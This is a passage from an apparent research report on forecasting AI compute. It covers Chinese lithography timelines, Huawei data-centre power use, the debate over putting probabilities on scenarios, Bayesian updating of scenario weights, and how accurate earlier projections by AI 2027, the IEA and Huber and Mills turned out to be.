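### When could China make its own lithography machines?

Chinese factories make advanced chips with imported lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell China an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC instead uses an older type, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. It exposes each wafer several times to reach the 7-nanometre generation. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024 and can still buy one model capable of 7-nanometre production.

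AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (2026), written with the newsletter The Substrate, estimates when Chinese machines could support large-scale commercial production. One of its two methods based on ASML's history adds the time the global industry took to go from starting development to commercial use to China's start date. For EUV, the industry took 23 years, from a research consortium in 1997 to TSMC's 5-nanometre production in 2020. China's effort began in 2015 or 2021, depending on what counts as a serious start, so this method gives 2038 or 2044.

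The other method matches China's best machine to an ASML machine of similar maturity. A Chinese EUV prototype reported in 2025 resembles ASML's demonstration tools of 2006 to 2008. ASML's customers needed another 12 to 14 years to reach commercial production. At the same pace, China would reach it between 2037 and 2039.

| Milestone in large-scale commercial use | From the industry's history | From comparable machines |
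|---|---|---|
| Chinese DUV machines for 7-nanometre chips | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| Chinese EUV machines for 5-nanometre chips | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

These ranges rest on the experience of essentially one company, and China has advantages that ASML lacked. Its engineers know which approaches worked, and they can take imported machines apart. The EUV project has hired former ASML employees, and hackers have repeatedly broken into ASML. The third phase of China's main state chip fund has $48 billion to invest. AI systems may also speed up the research, though nobody can estimate well by how much.

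Other differences point to slower progress. ASML worked with suppliers that already led the world in optics and lasers, and TSMC tested ASML's machines on real production lines. Chinese chip makers have avoided domestic lithography machines when they could get ASML's, so the domestic machines have had little such testing. SMIC has reportedly been trying out a 28-nanometre DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a company in Huawei's network. Wide adoption by SMIC would be better evidence of progress than another prototype.

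Even if China developed lithography machines twice as fast as ASML did, its capacity in 2030 would change little. Counting from its 2025 prototypes, it would start commercial EUV production in 2031 or 2032. It could reach the DUV milestone between 2029 and 2031, too late for new machines to add much to 2030 output. The analyst Dylan Patel expects fully Chinese DUV tools and "pre-commercial" EUV tools by 2030. His EUV forecast may not be much faster, since "pre-commercial" also describes the machines ASML had from 2006 to 2019.

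Export policy could still lower China's output before 2030. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would ban the remaining sales of DUV lithography machines to China. IFP points out that these machines can produce advanced HBM as well as 7-nanometre processors, so a ban could also slow the expansion in memory production that the higher estimates depend on.

### The case for faster progress

Chinese companies may get more from each chip than its rated speed suggests. Huawei plans to ship the Atlas 950 SuperPoD this quarter. It links up to 8,192 chips in one fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's current racks. By Epoch AI's figures for 4-bit calculations, the full Huawei system has about 17 times the peak speed of one Nvidia rack with B300 chips. Such a system suits models that divide their work among many specialised parts, because each chip has to hold and run fewer parts.

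The comparison makes Huawei's system look better than it is, because customers can also connect many Nvidia racks. Inside one rack, every Nvidia chip can communicate with every other at full speed, whereas data crossing Huawei's system passes through several shared layers that can become congested. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how much this matters. Linking chips also does not increase the total number that China has.

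Better software could narrow the gap further. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. But scarcity gives Chinese developers a strong reason to fix it, and each problem they find helps Huawei improve its next chip. The potential gain is large. Changing only the inference software on one Nvidia system raised its output almost fivefold. In one sign of progress, Meituan, a delivery company, reports that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. Better software would raise the useful work per H100e but not the number of H100e,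 so forecasts in that unit would miss the improvement.

China could also concentrate its chips in one project. If its stock reaches about 3.5 million H100e at the end of 2026 (1.8 million held a year earlier, 1.1 million from new domestic chips, and the rest smuggled or licensed), it would have only 7% of a world total of 50 million. But a leading training run uses about 2.5% of the world's compute, or 1.25 million H100e, so the government could match one by directing a little over a third of the country's chips to a single model. This would be difficult because the chips belong to rival companies, are spread across many sites and run on incompatible software. Pooling them would also take compute away from the services those companies sell.

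The argument from cheap energy is weaker for the years to 2030. China has several times the generating capacity of the United States, so power shortages are less likely to delay its data centres, but spare power does not increase the supply of memory. Energy is also a small part of the cost. If a Chinese chip needs one extra kilowatt per H100e and runs at 70% load, and electricity costs an assumed $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $490 a year, while the hardware and buildings cost tens of thousands of dollars.

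China's cheap energy could matter more if American growth stalls for lack of power. A participant in a 2025 LessWrong discussion, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, thought China had a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030 for this reason, combined with a possible EUV breakthrough. According to the lithography forecast, such a breakthrough is unlikely until well into the 2030s. If Taiwan's chip exports were interrupted, the gap would narrow sooner because American supply would fall.

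### Does a 15% share fit?

Europe 2031's 15% of 373 GW is 56 GW. Comparing that with Huawei's chips requires knowing how much power they use, and the best evidence comes from a site in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images of cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that the campus has 81,000 H100e, 170 MW of IT power and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. That is 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100e, almost twice the figure for OpenAI's fleet, and $79,000 per H100e, compared with $50,000 at Amazon's New Carlisle campus.

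Newer chips may not reduce the power needed per H100e soon. Epoch AI expects a building with Ascend 950s to open at the site in early 2028. It would add about 37,000 H100e and 135 MW, or 3.6 kW per H100e. Later Ascends will be faster mainly because Huawei plans to put more silicon in each package, which also tends to raise power use.

Cooling and other building loads raise the 2.1 kilowatts to about 2.7. The table below applies this figure, and half of it, to three paths for Huawei's output. All three start with 0.9 million H100e in 2026 and 1 million each in 2027 and 2028. The first path then stays flat. In the second, Chinese HBM capacity grows tenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, which Epoch AI considers reasonable for CXMT. In the third, it grows eighteenfold, as in the optimistic variant. Each total also includes a quarter of Huawei's output again for other Chinese designers,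 the 1.8 million H100e already in China at the end of 2025, and half a million foreign chips a year.

| Chinese memory after 2028 | Stock at end of 2030 (million H100e) | GW at 2.7 kW per H100e | GW at 1.35 kW per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further growth in output | 10 | 28 (8%) | 14 (4%) |
| Tenfold growth from 2026 | 22 | 59 (16%) | 30 (8%) |
| Eighteenfold growth from 2026 | 32 | 85 (23%) | 43 (11%) |

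The percentages are shares of 373 GW. The figures are rough, and they overstate power use for the Nvidia chips in the stock. By these figures, China can reach 15%, or 56 GW, if its memory makers expand about as fast as analysts expect and its chips remain inefficient. If chip efficiency doubles, even the optimistic path falls short of 56 GW. In computing power, 22 million H100e would be 4% of the 494 million in the Overflow scenario.

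Money is a further obstacle. At Horinger's cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, growing from roughly 3.5 GW to 56 GW would cost about $1.5 trillion, or $300 billion a year for five years. According to the LessWrong discussion, American companies invested four to five times as much as their Chinese counterparts. If that ratio still holds, American spending of $745 billion in 2026 implies $150–190 billion in China, so Chinese spending would have to average well above its 2026 level.

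On all three paths, China has only about 7 million H100e, or 19 GW, at the end of 2028. That is about 9% of the total on the world path reconstructed from Europe 2031, less than China's share today. China's share could fall over the next two years and still reach 15% in 2031, because most of the Chinese memory needed to reach that level would arrive in 2029 and 2030.

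## Should scenarios be given probabilities?

Under the three paths for Chinese memory, China's share of world capacity at the end of 2030 ranges from 4% to 23%. A planner will want to know how likely each path is, but most scenario authors decline to give probabilities. They have good reasons, though these apply less strongly to chip output in 2030 than to the century-long problems that made the dispute over probabilities famous.

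### The case for leaving them out

The Government Office for Science treats estimates of likelihood as outside the scope of its 2030 scenarios. It distinguishes risk, where analysts can calculate the odds, from deep uncertainty, where they don't even know the range of possible outcomes and more data will not help.

*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) defines uncertainty as deep when decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what probabilities to give its inputs, or which values to use in ranking the results. AI compute fits this definition at least in part. The IEA and Europe 2031 disagree about whether power or lithography will set the limit. Forecasters have no set of similar cases from which to estimate the chance that Washington will cap exports to its allies in 2028. A ministry that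 wants compute under its own country's law would rank the same outcomes differently from one that wants cheap compute.

Lempert and colleagues also expect poorly founded probabilities to do harm. Experts routinely underestimate uncertainty, so a plan based on their odds may cover too few futures. Officials tend to believe the experts whose probabilities support the policy they already favour. Readers also treat a written probability as a measurement. If a report gives three growth paths odds of 30%, 50% and 20%, the middle one will probably become "the forecast" in later briefings, even though the report gives it only a 50% chance of being right.

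Some sets of scenarios cannot be given probabilities as they stand. The five British scenarios are not mutually exclusive, since their authors expect the real future to combine elements of several or to move from one to another, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. The scenarios also leave out any intervention by the British government, so a probability would describe a world without the policies that departments use the scenarios to test.

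### The case for putting them in

The main argument for giving probabilities is that readers assign odds anyway. Lempert and colleagues summarise their opponents as saying that decision-makers who get no probabilities from experts will make their own estimates, for political reasons. Even documents that disclaim likelihoods contain hints of them. The British summary says AI systems will "likely" become more autonomous by 2030, and finds rapid adoption "in most futures". A reader could easily take "most futures" to mean "probably", although experts picked the original scenarios for variety.

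Unweighted scenarios also leave many investments unranked. Suppose a utility can build a large substation for AI campuses, which would gain $3 billion if compute grows fast and lose $1 billion if it grows slowly. A smaller project would gain $1 billion either way. With *p* as the probability of fast growth, the substation has the higher expected value when

3*p* − (1 − *p*) > 1, which means *p* > 0.5.

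The utility needs to judge whether the probability is above or below one half, though it doesn't need an exact figure. It could skip that judgment only if one project were better in both scenarios.

Lempert and colleagues would accept this use of probability, but they object to starting from odds that experts are supposed to agree on. They instead start with a plan, look for futures in which it does badly, and then ask how likely those futures would have to be for another plan to be better. The threshold of 0.5 is a small example of this approach.

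### What happened with climate scenarios

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions in the 21st century, produced with six computer models. The scenario team, with Nakicenovic as lead author, argued that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of them. Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, objected that combating global warming requires first assessing how likely it is. Two months later, in the same journal, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, argued that researchers should study every possible outcome rather than guess which was most likely.

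That same month, climate modellers who wanted a probability distribution for future warming gave 35 of the scenarios equal weight. Equal weighting isn't neutral, because it assigns more probability to a type of future whenever authors write more versions of it.

RCP8.5 was the highest emissions path in a later set. According to Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario*, researchers created it in 2011 as a "very high baseline" that would warm the world by nearly 5°C, and never meant it as a forecast. Yet some commentators called it "business as usual", which implied that it was the most likely outcome, according to *The IPCC has indicated extreme climate scenarios are no longer plausible*. One of the lead developers has since described it as a "low-probability, high-risk scenario". When scientists judged such high emissions implausible in 2026, President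 Trump declared that the UN's projections had been wrong. If the researchers had published a low probability with the scenario in 2011, it would have been harder to present it as the most likely outcome, or later as a failed forecast.

The newest climate scenarios still have no probabilities. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, explain that estimating them depends on subjective judgements that researchers do not widely share. But they require every scenario to have a "non-negligible likelihood", and they roughly rank the scenarios by expecting the highest and lowest paths to be less likely than those in between.

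Compute in 2030 is easier to forecast than emissions in 2100, because much of the chip output of 2028 and 2029 depends on factories that companies have already started. Expertise seems to help with long-range forecasts on some topics but not others. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts* analysed judgements that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation but not at predicting changes to national borders. Chip production is like proliferation in that both need large, slow and fairly visible projects. American export policy, which changed repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, seems more like border changes. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that a planner could reasonably give a probability for chip output but not for export rules.

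### Why a detailed story is less likely than its outline

Every event that a story requires can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged. For three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A happens) × P(C if A and B happen).

Take the Rationing scenario, with probabilities chosen only for illustration. Suppose there is a 50% chance that memory makers fall far behind their orders in 2027. If they do, there is a 20% chance that the US government caps exports to nearly every country, and if it does, a 70% chance that the United States ends the decade with about 80% of the world's compute. The whole scenario then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 7%, while its outline, a memory shortage, has a probability of 50%. Adding the exact total of 243 million H100e would bring the scenario's probability close to zero.

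People often judge a scenario more likely when details are added to it. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second estimate should have been no higher, because it required both events, but it was more than three times as high. In a similar test, 245 Canadian students judged a deadly flood more likely when the question included an earthquake as its cause.

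| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Estimate for the outcome alone | Estimate with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Russia invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The estimates are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating. Different people judged each version, so nobody in these tests contradicted themselves, but people did in other experiments. In one, 58% of students thought a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question combined one man's heart attack with the age of a second, unrelated man, the error rate fell to 29%. The causal link between age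 and heart attacks therefore accounted for much of the error. This is a problem for scenario writers, because a good scenario supplies such links.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but warned against using them as the main way of estimating probabilities. People also tend to overestimate the chance that a plan made up of likely steps will succeed, and to underestimate the chance that it will fail in one of many unlikely ways. Suppose a data centre needs a permit, a grid connection, finance, chips and a tenant, and has a 90% chance of getting each one on time if the earlier ones came on time. Its chance of opening on time is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

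#### When experts put odds on every branch

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who scored experts' predictions over almost 20 years, also tested how a scenario exercise affects the probabilities they give. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes a test from around the time of Quebec's referendum on independence. When experts were asked simply whether Canada would break up, their probabilities added up to 1. Tetlock then split the outcomes into many combinations of election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of acrimony. The experts' probabilities for these added up to 1.58 on average, although only one combination could come true.

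Experts whom Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many ideas and are normally the better forecasters, gave probabilities that totalled 2.09. "Hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, resisted the scenario exercise. Even after the probabilities were forced back to a total of 1, the foxes' forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'. Econlib (2006) adds that the exercise raised probabilities for events that did not happen, most of all among foxes who specialised in the topic.

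*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reported a later randomised experiment whose results were more favourable to scenarios. Some forecasters received about 45 minutes of training in scenario thinking, others received the same amount in probability, and the rest received none. The experiment measured accuracy by the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, on which 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. In the first week of a question, people working alone averaged 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. Across all conditions in the first year, forecasters with probability training were the most accurate, followed by those with scenario training and then those with none.

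The two results are compatible, because the scenario training warned forecasters not to let the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 1. Imagining more futures seems to help people who then check this sum. But the tournament provides little evidence about forecasts for 2030, because its questions stayed open for only 102 days on average.

These experiments are evidence against judging a scenario's probability from its story, which planners are likely to do if they are given no probabilities. It is safer to divide a measurable quantity, such as chip output in 2030, into ranges that do not overlap and together cover every possibility, and to give each range a probability. Scenario writers can then use the stories to show how each range might come about.

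### From scenarios to forecasting questions

In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) proposed combining scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting. They consider scenarios alone too broad to act on. A RAND study of China in 2050, for example, had four scenarios, ranging from triumph to implosion. Forecasts have the opposite fault, because each covers only one narrow event. Even the best forecasters also do little better than chance on events three to five years away, although the best in Tetlock's tournament team scored 30% better than CIA analysts with access to classified information.

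Scoblic and Tetlock therefore ask a cluster of short-range questions whose answers would differ between scenarios, rather than asking for the probability of a whole scenario. Their questions for a scenario in which China triumphs included whether it would control the island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020 and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. Each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", which means that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will there be a compute shortage in 2028?" fails because a shortage could mean high prices, long waiting times or idle data centres.

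In 2026 RAND and Metaculus, a platform that collects probability forecasts from a large crowd, turned this idea into a five-step procedure called integrated strategic forecasting.

1. Project managers, subject experts, forecasters and the eventual users agree on the topic, the period and the aim.
2. The team writes scenarios in the usual way and breaks each one down into drivers, such as chip supply, then into smaller drivers and observable signals, or signposts. It turns the signals into questions with definite answers and keeps those with the highest value of information.
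3. It arranges the questions on a map that links each one to its signal and driver.
4. As forecasts change, the team feeds the probabilities and the forecasters' reasons back into the scenarios. A surprising answer is a reason to rethink the breakdown.
5. The team briefs decision-makers in time for their planning cycle and starts again.

A question has high value of information when its answer would change what someone does, and none when it is equally likely to resolve "yes" in every scenario.

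*Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) responds to six commentaries, several of which doubted that scenarios and probabilistic forecasting could be combined under deep uncertainty. Choosing the signposts may be the hardest part. Axios' *A new science of prediction* notes that journalists ignored the original paper on the gene-editing technique CRISPR in 2012. Scoblic and Tetlock cite an analysis of nearly two million American diplomatic cables from the 1970s, which found that diplomats were often bad at telling which current events would matter. They think a varied cluster of questions reduces the danger of choosing badly, because no single signpost can decide the result. Even if the answers are forecast well, someone still has to judge how strongly each one favours each scenario.

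#### Four questions about compute

The next table applies the procedure to the Overflow and Rationing scenarios. All four questions could have answers by the end of 2028.

| Driver | Question | What "yes" would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Chip output | On 30 June 2028, will Epoch AI's central estimate of worldwide AI chip sales in 2027 be at least 60 million H100e? | Overflow |
| Investment | Will Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft report more than $1 trillion of capital expenditure in total for the four quarters of 2027? | Overflow, though high chip prices could also cause it |
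| Export policy | On 31 December 2028, will US rules require a licence to ship Nvidia's B300 to a French company's data centre in France? | Rationing |
| Location | On 30 September 2028, will Epoch AI's estimates from customs data show less than 65% of new compute in 2027 going to the United States? | Overflow |

The fixed dates stop later revisions to the data from reopening a question. The 65% threshold for location lies between the two scenarios, since the United States would take an average of 48% of new compute from 2027 to 2030 in Overflow and about 82% in Rationing. The threshold of 60 million H100e tests whether chip output doubles from 2026. Output grows less than that in 2027 in both scenarios, so a "no" would be little help in telling which one was happening. A planner who cared only about those two scenarios could lower the threshold to 42 million, between the 36 million of Rationing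 and the 48 million of Overflow.

A European ministry would learn most from the questions on export policy and location, because both affect its country's share of the world total. An equipment supplier might care only about the first two questions.

### Weights from simulation and from experts

Analysts can use simulation to estimate probabilities when past frequencies cannot supply them. They give each uncertain input a range, then run the model thousands of times, each time with values drawn at random from those ranges. The share of runs that end in a given outcome is the probability of that outcome if the model and the ranges are right.

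Epoch AI applied this method to the number of AI models that developers will train with very large amounts of compute. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the threshold is 10²⁶ operations over a whole training run, which xAI's Grok-3 was the first model in its data to pass, in February 2025. The calculation starts with the largest training run of each year. Its compute depends on how much the developer spends on hardware, how much speed each dollar buys and how long the run lasts. Epoch AI then uses the historical spread of model sizes to estimate how other models compare with the largest, draws a sample of models for the year, and counts those above the threshold. Three inputs differ between its scenarios:

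| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest training run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10²⁶ operations by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Each scenario has an 80% interval around its count, but the interval covers only the inputs that all three share, such as price-performance. The simulation therefore gives probabilities within each scenario but not for the scenarios themselves. Epoch AI also used judgement in setting the inputs, lowering the investment figures in the median and aggressive scenarios after an early version implied an unreasonable demand for power in 2030.

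On 24 March 2025, Epoch AI also asked 13 of its staff to forecast hardware spending on the largest run in 2028 and the number of models close to the largest in size in 2027, giving a median and 10th and 90th percentiles for each. The chosen paths roughly match the average answers, but this is a weak check because the forecasters were colleagues of the people who built the model. The forecast is also becoming outdated. If spending triples each year to reach $200 billion in 2030, it will be about $22 billion in 2028. Amazon's New Carlisle campus cost $35 billion. If about $11 billion of that went on buildings, the campus already has roughly $24 billion of hardware, and a training run that used all of it would reach the 2028 figure two years early.

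A simulation can produce weights for scenarios if they are defined as ranges of its output. Take the average yearly growth factor of chip output from 2026 to 2030, starting from 30 million H100e:

- Constrained growth: below 1.4, so that output in 2030 is less than 115 million H100e.
- Trend growth: between 1.4 and 2, or 115 to 480 million.
- Accelerated growth: above 2, or more than 480 million.

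"Trend" here means a gradual slowdown like the one Dean projected. The 2.5-fold growth of recent years would count as accelerated if it lasted until 2030. Suppose an analyst thinks the growth factor has a median of 1.6 and an 80% chance of lying between 1.15 and 2.25. If the runs are drawn from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about 30% fall in the constrained range, 50% in the trend range and 20% in the accelerated range.

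Those weights assume that a single growth factor holds for all four years. If the simulation instead draws a factor for each year independently from the same distribution, fast and slow years partly cancel out. The weights become about 15%, 80% and 5%, so the extremes lose most of their probability. Shortages of memory and factories last for several years, so independent draws probably make the future look too predictable.

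### Updating the weights

Starting weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 are only a first guess, and they should change as evidence arrives. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new weight = old weight × likelihood ÷ sum of (old weight × likelihood) over all scenarios

The likelihood is the probability of seeing the evidence if that scenario is true. Suppose chip output at least doubles in 2027, so that the first of the four questions resolves "yes". An analyst might give this a probability of 0.1 under constrained growth, 0.5 under trend growth and 0.8 under accelerated growth.

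| | Constrained | Trend | Accelerated | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Likelihood of a fast 2027 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | |
| Weight × likelihood | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| New weight after a fast 2027 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 1 |
| New weight if 2027 is not fast | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 1 |

The sum, 0.44, is also the analyst's probability that the fast year will happen. If a crowd of good forecasters put it at 0.7, the analyst would have reason to reconsider the starting weights or the likelihoods before 2027 is over.

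The result depends heavily on likelihoods that nobody can look up. Only their ratios matter, so halving all three would change nothing, but changing one relative to the others can matter a great deal:

| Likelihoods (constrained, trend, accelerated) | New weights |
|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.07, 0.57, 0.36 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.18, 0.50, 0.32 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.20, 0.54, 0.26 |
| 0.02, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.02, 0.45, 0.54 |

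The second row is easy to defend. After a doubling in 2027, output would stay in the constrained range if it then grew by less than 1.24-fold a year. An analyst who expects another glut in memory chips would not be surprised by a fast year followed by three slow ones, and so would keep the probability of constrained growth at 18%, two and a half times the figure in the first row. That difference could decide whether a company builds a power plant that pays off only if growth continues.

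Analysts can also mistakenly count the same evidence twice. High chip sales and high capital expenditure largely reflect the same purchases. If the first two questions both resolved "yes" and the analyst applied the original likelihoods for each, the weight on accelerated growth would rise to 0.50 instead of 0.36, and the weight on constrained growth would fall to 0.01. Before using the second answer, the analyst should estimate how likely high spending is in each scenario given high chip sales. Those likelihoods would be much closer together, so the second answer would hardly change the weights.

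## How accurate have earlier projections been?

Analysts who put probabilities on growth paths would ideally start from how earlier forecasts turned out, but the record for AI compute is short. Romeo Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* and the IEA's first detailed projection of AI's electricity demand both appeared in April 2025, so there are less than two years of outcomes to test them against.

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity, and all computing equipment about 13%. They expected half of the grid to be powering the digital economy within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article and the dispute that followed.

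Dean's projections have been too low so far, by roughly 10% to 30% for chips and by as much as half for power. The IEA's projected total for 2025 was accurate. Huber and Mills started their forecast from an estimate of then-current levels that was already four to eight times too high.

### Matching units and dates

How accurate a forecast looks can depend on which published figure it is compared with. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates Epoch AI's first world total, just over 15 million H100e, to 8 January 2026. Compared with that total, Dean's forecast of 18 million for the end of 2025 looked almost a fifth too high. In May, Epoch AI put sales through the end of 2025 at about 20 million, which made the same forecast 10% too low. Most of the change probably came from the fourth quarter, since Epoch AI's quarterly data in late January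 still relied on Nvidia accounts that ended on 26 October.

Dean's and Epoch AI's units are closely comparable. Dean converted chips into H100e by total processing performance, while Epoch AI converts them by 8-bit speed, but Epoch AI notes that the choice rarely matters. Dean also left out chips far less efficient than the H100, such as Nvidia's H20. The H20 made up less than 1% of the computing power sold in the first three quarters of 2025.

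Spending projections are harder to check. Five large technology companies spent $400 billion in 2025, but that total covers more than AI and excludes all other companies. The IEA's figure of $580 billion for all data centres worldwide allows a closer comparison. If AI accounted for 70% to 78% of that (the upper figure is AI's share of spending in McKinsey's central scenario), AI data centres cost $400–450 billion.

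The figures for 2026 in the table are estimates for a year that has not ended.

| Projection | Quantity | Projected | Outcome or latest estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and Mills, May 1999 | Internet's share of US electricity at the time | 8% | About 1% | 8 times too high |
| Huber and Mills, May 1999 | Share of all computing equipment at the time | 13% | About 3% | 4 times too high |
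| Dean, April 2025 | Chip output in 2025 (million H100e) | 11 | 13–14 | About 20% low |
| Dean, April 2025 | Stock, end of 2025 (million H100e) | 18 | 20 sold, 12–16 running | 10% low against sales |
| Dean, April 2025 | Spending on AI data centres in 2025 | $400 billion | $400–450 billion | Close |
| Dean, April 2025 | Power of whole AI data centres, end of 2025 (GW) | 15 | 17–29 | 12–48% low |
| Dean, April 2025 | Chip output in 2026 (million H100e) | 25 | 30–35 | 17–29% low |
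| Dean, April 2025 | Stock, end of 2026 (million H100e) | 40 | 50–55 | 20–27% low |
| Dean, April 2025 | Power of whole AI data centres, end of 2026 (GW) | 29 | About 60 | Half |
| IEA, April 2025 | Growth in data-centre electricity use in 2025 | About 17% | 17% | On target |
| IEA, April 2025 | Data-centre electricity use in 2030 (TWh) | 945 | No outcome yet; the IEA now projects 950 | Untested |

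### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean's figure for the stock at the end of 2025 was close partly because two errors cancelled out. Dean put the stock at the end of 2024 at 8.5 million H100e, almost a quarter higher than the total of about 6.9 million from Epoch AI's quarterly data. Output in 2025 then exceeded the forecast by about as much, and the stock roughly tripled instead of doubling.

The high starting point comes from the estimate for 2023. Dean estimated that Nvidia shipped 1.2 million H100e that year, close to Epoch AI's 1.1 million, but assumed that this was only 60% of the market and that Google's chips made up most of the rest. Epoch AI's data put Google's chips at about 0.2 million H100e.

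In 2026 the errors no longer cancel, and Dean's forecast of 25 million H100e from all designers together looks too low. In Epoch AI's September model, Nvidia alone produces 23 million. Google's chips added about 3 million in the second and third quarters, according to Epoch AI, and Huawei should add 0.9 million over the year. Those three exceed Dean's total without counting Amazon, AMD or the other half of Google's year. If Nvidia keeps the two-thirds share of computing power it had in late 2025, world output will be about 35 million. For the total to be only 30 million, Nvidia's share would have to rise to 77%. Dean's forecast is still only about three months behind events, since it reaches 50 million H100e around the end of March 2027.

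The forecast was least accurate on power. Dean assumed that chips produced in 2025 would need 0.75 kilowatts per H100e, including the rest of the data centre. Based on Epoch AI's data, the chips sold in the third quarter of 2025 had a rated power of about 0.55 kilowatts per H100e on their own, or about 1.1 kilowatts with the rest of the data centre. A grid operator who trusted the forecast because its chip count was good would have planned for far too little power.

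AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) assesses the group's own forecast by comparing how fast each measure moved with how fast the scenario predicted it would move. Compute growth was mostly on pace, but progress across all quantitative measures averaged about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, reached 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. Seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, and weighting all 15 equally raises the average to 75%.

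The size of the largest training run was one possible exception within compute. AI Futures Project's best guess in February 2026 was that no company had yet carried out a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, though it stressed how little companies disclose. If that is right, the largest training run did not grow substantially in a year when the world's compute tripled.

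### How a total can be right while its parts change

Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025, in line with the IEA's projection, while consumption at AI-focused sites rose by 50%. Very different combinations of growth at AI-focused and other sites could have produced the same overall increase.

Suppose AI-focused sites used a fifth of the 415 TWh that data centres consumed in 2024 (an illustrative share). With 50% growth they would add about 42 TWh, and all other sites would have to grow by only 8.6% for the total to reach 485 TWh. If AI had grown by 30%, the others would have needed 13.6%. Someone who saw only the total could not tell these two cases apart in 2025, but they lead to different places:

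| | AI grows 50%, the rest 8.6% | AI grows 30%, the rest 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Total in 2025 (TWh) | 485 | 485 |
| AI's share in 2025 | 26% | 22% |
| Total in 2030 if both rates continue (TWh) | 1,490 | 1,110 |
| AI's share in 2030 | 63% | 36% |

Neither set of rates is likely to last for five years. The fast-growing part makes up a larger share of the total every year, so an error in it that hardly affects the first total can greatly distort a later one. The two kinds of site also place different demands on the grid, because AI sites are larger and their load swings more sharply.

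The IEA's nearly unchanged figure for 2030 is little evidence of accuracy, because it shows only that two projections agree. The 2025 result is also a weaker test than it appears, because the IEA's figure for current consumption is itself a modelled estimate.

### The coal-burning internet

Huber and Mills built their estimate from individual devices. They assumed that a typical PC and its peripherals drew 1,000 watts, cited a survey in which the average user was online 12 hours a week, and concluded that each PC used about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year. Those figures give 624 kilowatt-hours, although Huber and Mills noted that business use was probably higher. They then assumed at least 100 million devices on the network and a total of 290 TWh, which is 2,900 kilowatt-hours per device if there were 100 million.

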